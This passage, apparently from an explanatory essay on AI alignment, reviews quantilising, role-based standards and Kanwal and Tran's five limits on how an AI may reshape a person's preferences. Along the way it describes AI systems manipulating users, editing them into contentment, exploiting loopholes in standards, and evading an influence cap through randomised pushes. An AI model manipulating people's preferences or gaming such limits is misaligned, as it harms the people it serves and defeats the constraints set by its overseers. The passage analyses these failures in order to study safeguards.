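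Quantilising depends on the original distribution being safe. If 10% of the posts on a platform are manipulative and those posts attract the most clicks, a quantiliser with q = 10% will show only them. Small risks also add up. After 10,000 independent decisions, each with a one in 10,000 risk of an edit, the chance of at least one edit is about 63%.

The machine also gives up the best plans and those people would almost never have thought of. Raising q makes it safer but less useful, and its defenders can also use it for only a limited number of decisions. A company whose competitors use maximisers may find these limits hard to accept.

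### Doing a job properly

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow the standards appropriate to its social role instead of trying to satisfy preferences, whether one person's or everyone's combined. They think the people the system affects should negotiate those standards. A general-purpose assistant, for instance, would try to be a good assistant rather than to satisfy its user as much as possible. People already judge doctors and teachers this way. A doctor who soothed Alice into ignoring her health problems would be a bad doctor, however pleased Alice was.

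Roles can supply the information missing from Bob's and Diana's numbers. Diana may have taken on a trainer because she wanted someone to push her, whereas Bob expected a news feed to inform him. The same pattern of scores can therefore justify a nudge in one case and not in the other. A role also limits what a system may do. For example, no reasonable description of a news editor's job includes rewiring readers or replacing them with more contented ones.

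However, people disagree about what roles require, and standards written for human jobs may not cover what a powerful machine can do. For example, no profession has much experience of designing new minds. If engineers turned the standards into a score and maximised it, the machine would also look for loopholes in them or try to change what people would agree to.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that designers don't have to build such a maximiser. They favour many systems with limited jobs, whose preferences may be consistent within a task without forming a single utility function. They also think agreeing on standards is a better way to handle lasting disagreement than adding up everyone's preferences. They present this as a research programme and don't claim that any one argument is decisive.

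### Regulating how preferences develop

Kanwal and Tran start from the premise that AI systems will influence people whatever their designers intend. They would let a machine pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, but only within limits on how it changes the person. They propose five:

- **Inner coherence.** The machine may not create too much conflict between a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values. If D(t) measures that conflict at step t, then Σ γᵗD(t) must stay below a set limit, where γ can give distant conflict less weight.
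- **Reflective endorsement.** Looking back from the end, the person must not regret what happened by more than a set amount.
- **Bounded influence.** If Δ(t) is the distance between the person's expected preferences with the machine and under some baseline, then Δ(t) must stay below a limit at every step, and ΣΔ(t) must stay within a total budget.
- **Epistemic integrity.** The machine may not, on average, increase the factual errors in beliefs that shape what the person wants.
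- **Empowerment.** The less certain the machine is about what someone wants, the more it should keep their options open.

Some of these limits would do little to stop a powerful editor. A person edited into perfect contentment has no inner conflict and no regrets, so the edit passes the first two tests. Requiring epistemic integrity would stop a machine from giving Anna false reports about the environment, but not from making her stop caring about it. The limit on influence provides most of the protection, because a complete edit would exceed any modest cap.

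One weakness of that limit is that it compares expected preferences, which are averages. Suppose preferences lie on a scale from −1 to 1 and Bob would naturally stay at 0. If a machine tosses a coin and pushes him to one end or the other, his expected preference is still 0, so the formula gives an influence of zero. Carroll and colleagues' definition would detect the influence because it compares whole distributions.

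The budget also treats a small lasting change like a large brief one. A shift of 0.5 for ten steps and a shift of 0.05 for a hundred steps both use 5 units. If influence raises its score, a maximiser will use the whole budget, much as a company might pollute up to the legal limit.

Kanwal and Tran leave the hardest choices open, including how to measure preferences, where to set the limits and which baseline to use. For a teaching system, they suggest using a human tutor as the baseline instead of no teaching. They admit that a baseline without intervention works badly when someone is already heading toward addiction or violence, because protecting that person's agency may require changing what they want.

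They argue that every design makes these choices anyway, usually without stating them, and that a formula at least opens them to debate. They also want stricter standards for systems that influence people more strongly and for longer. A tool with a slight, brief influence may need only a simple model of what its user wants, while a companion that talks to someone every day for years should meet much stricter limits.
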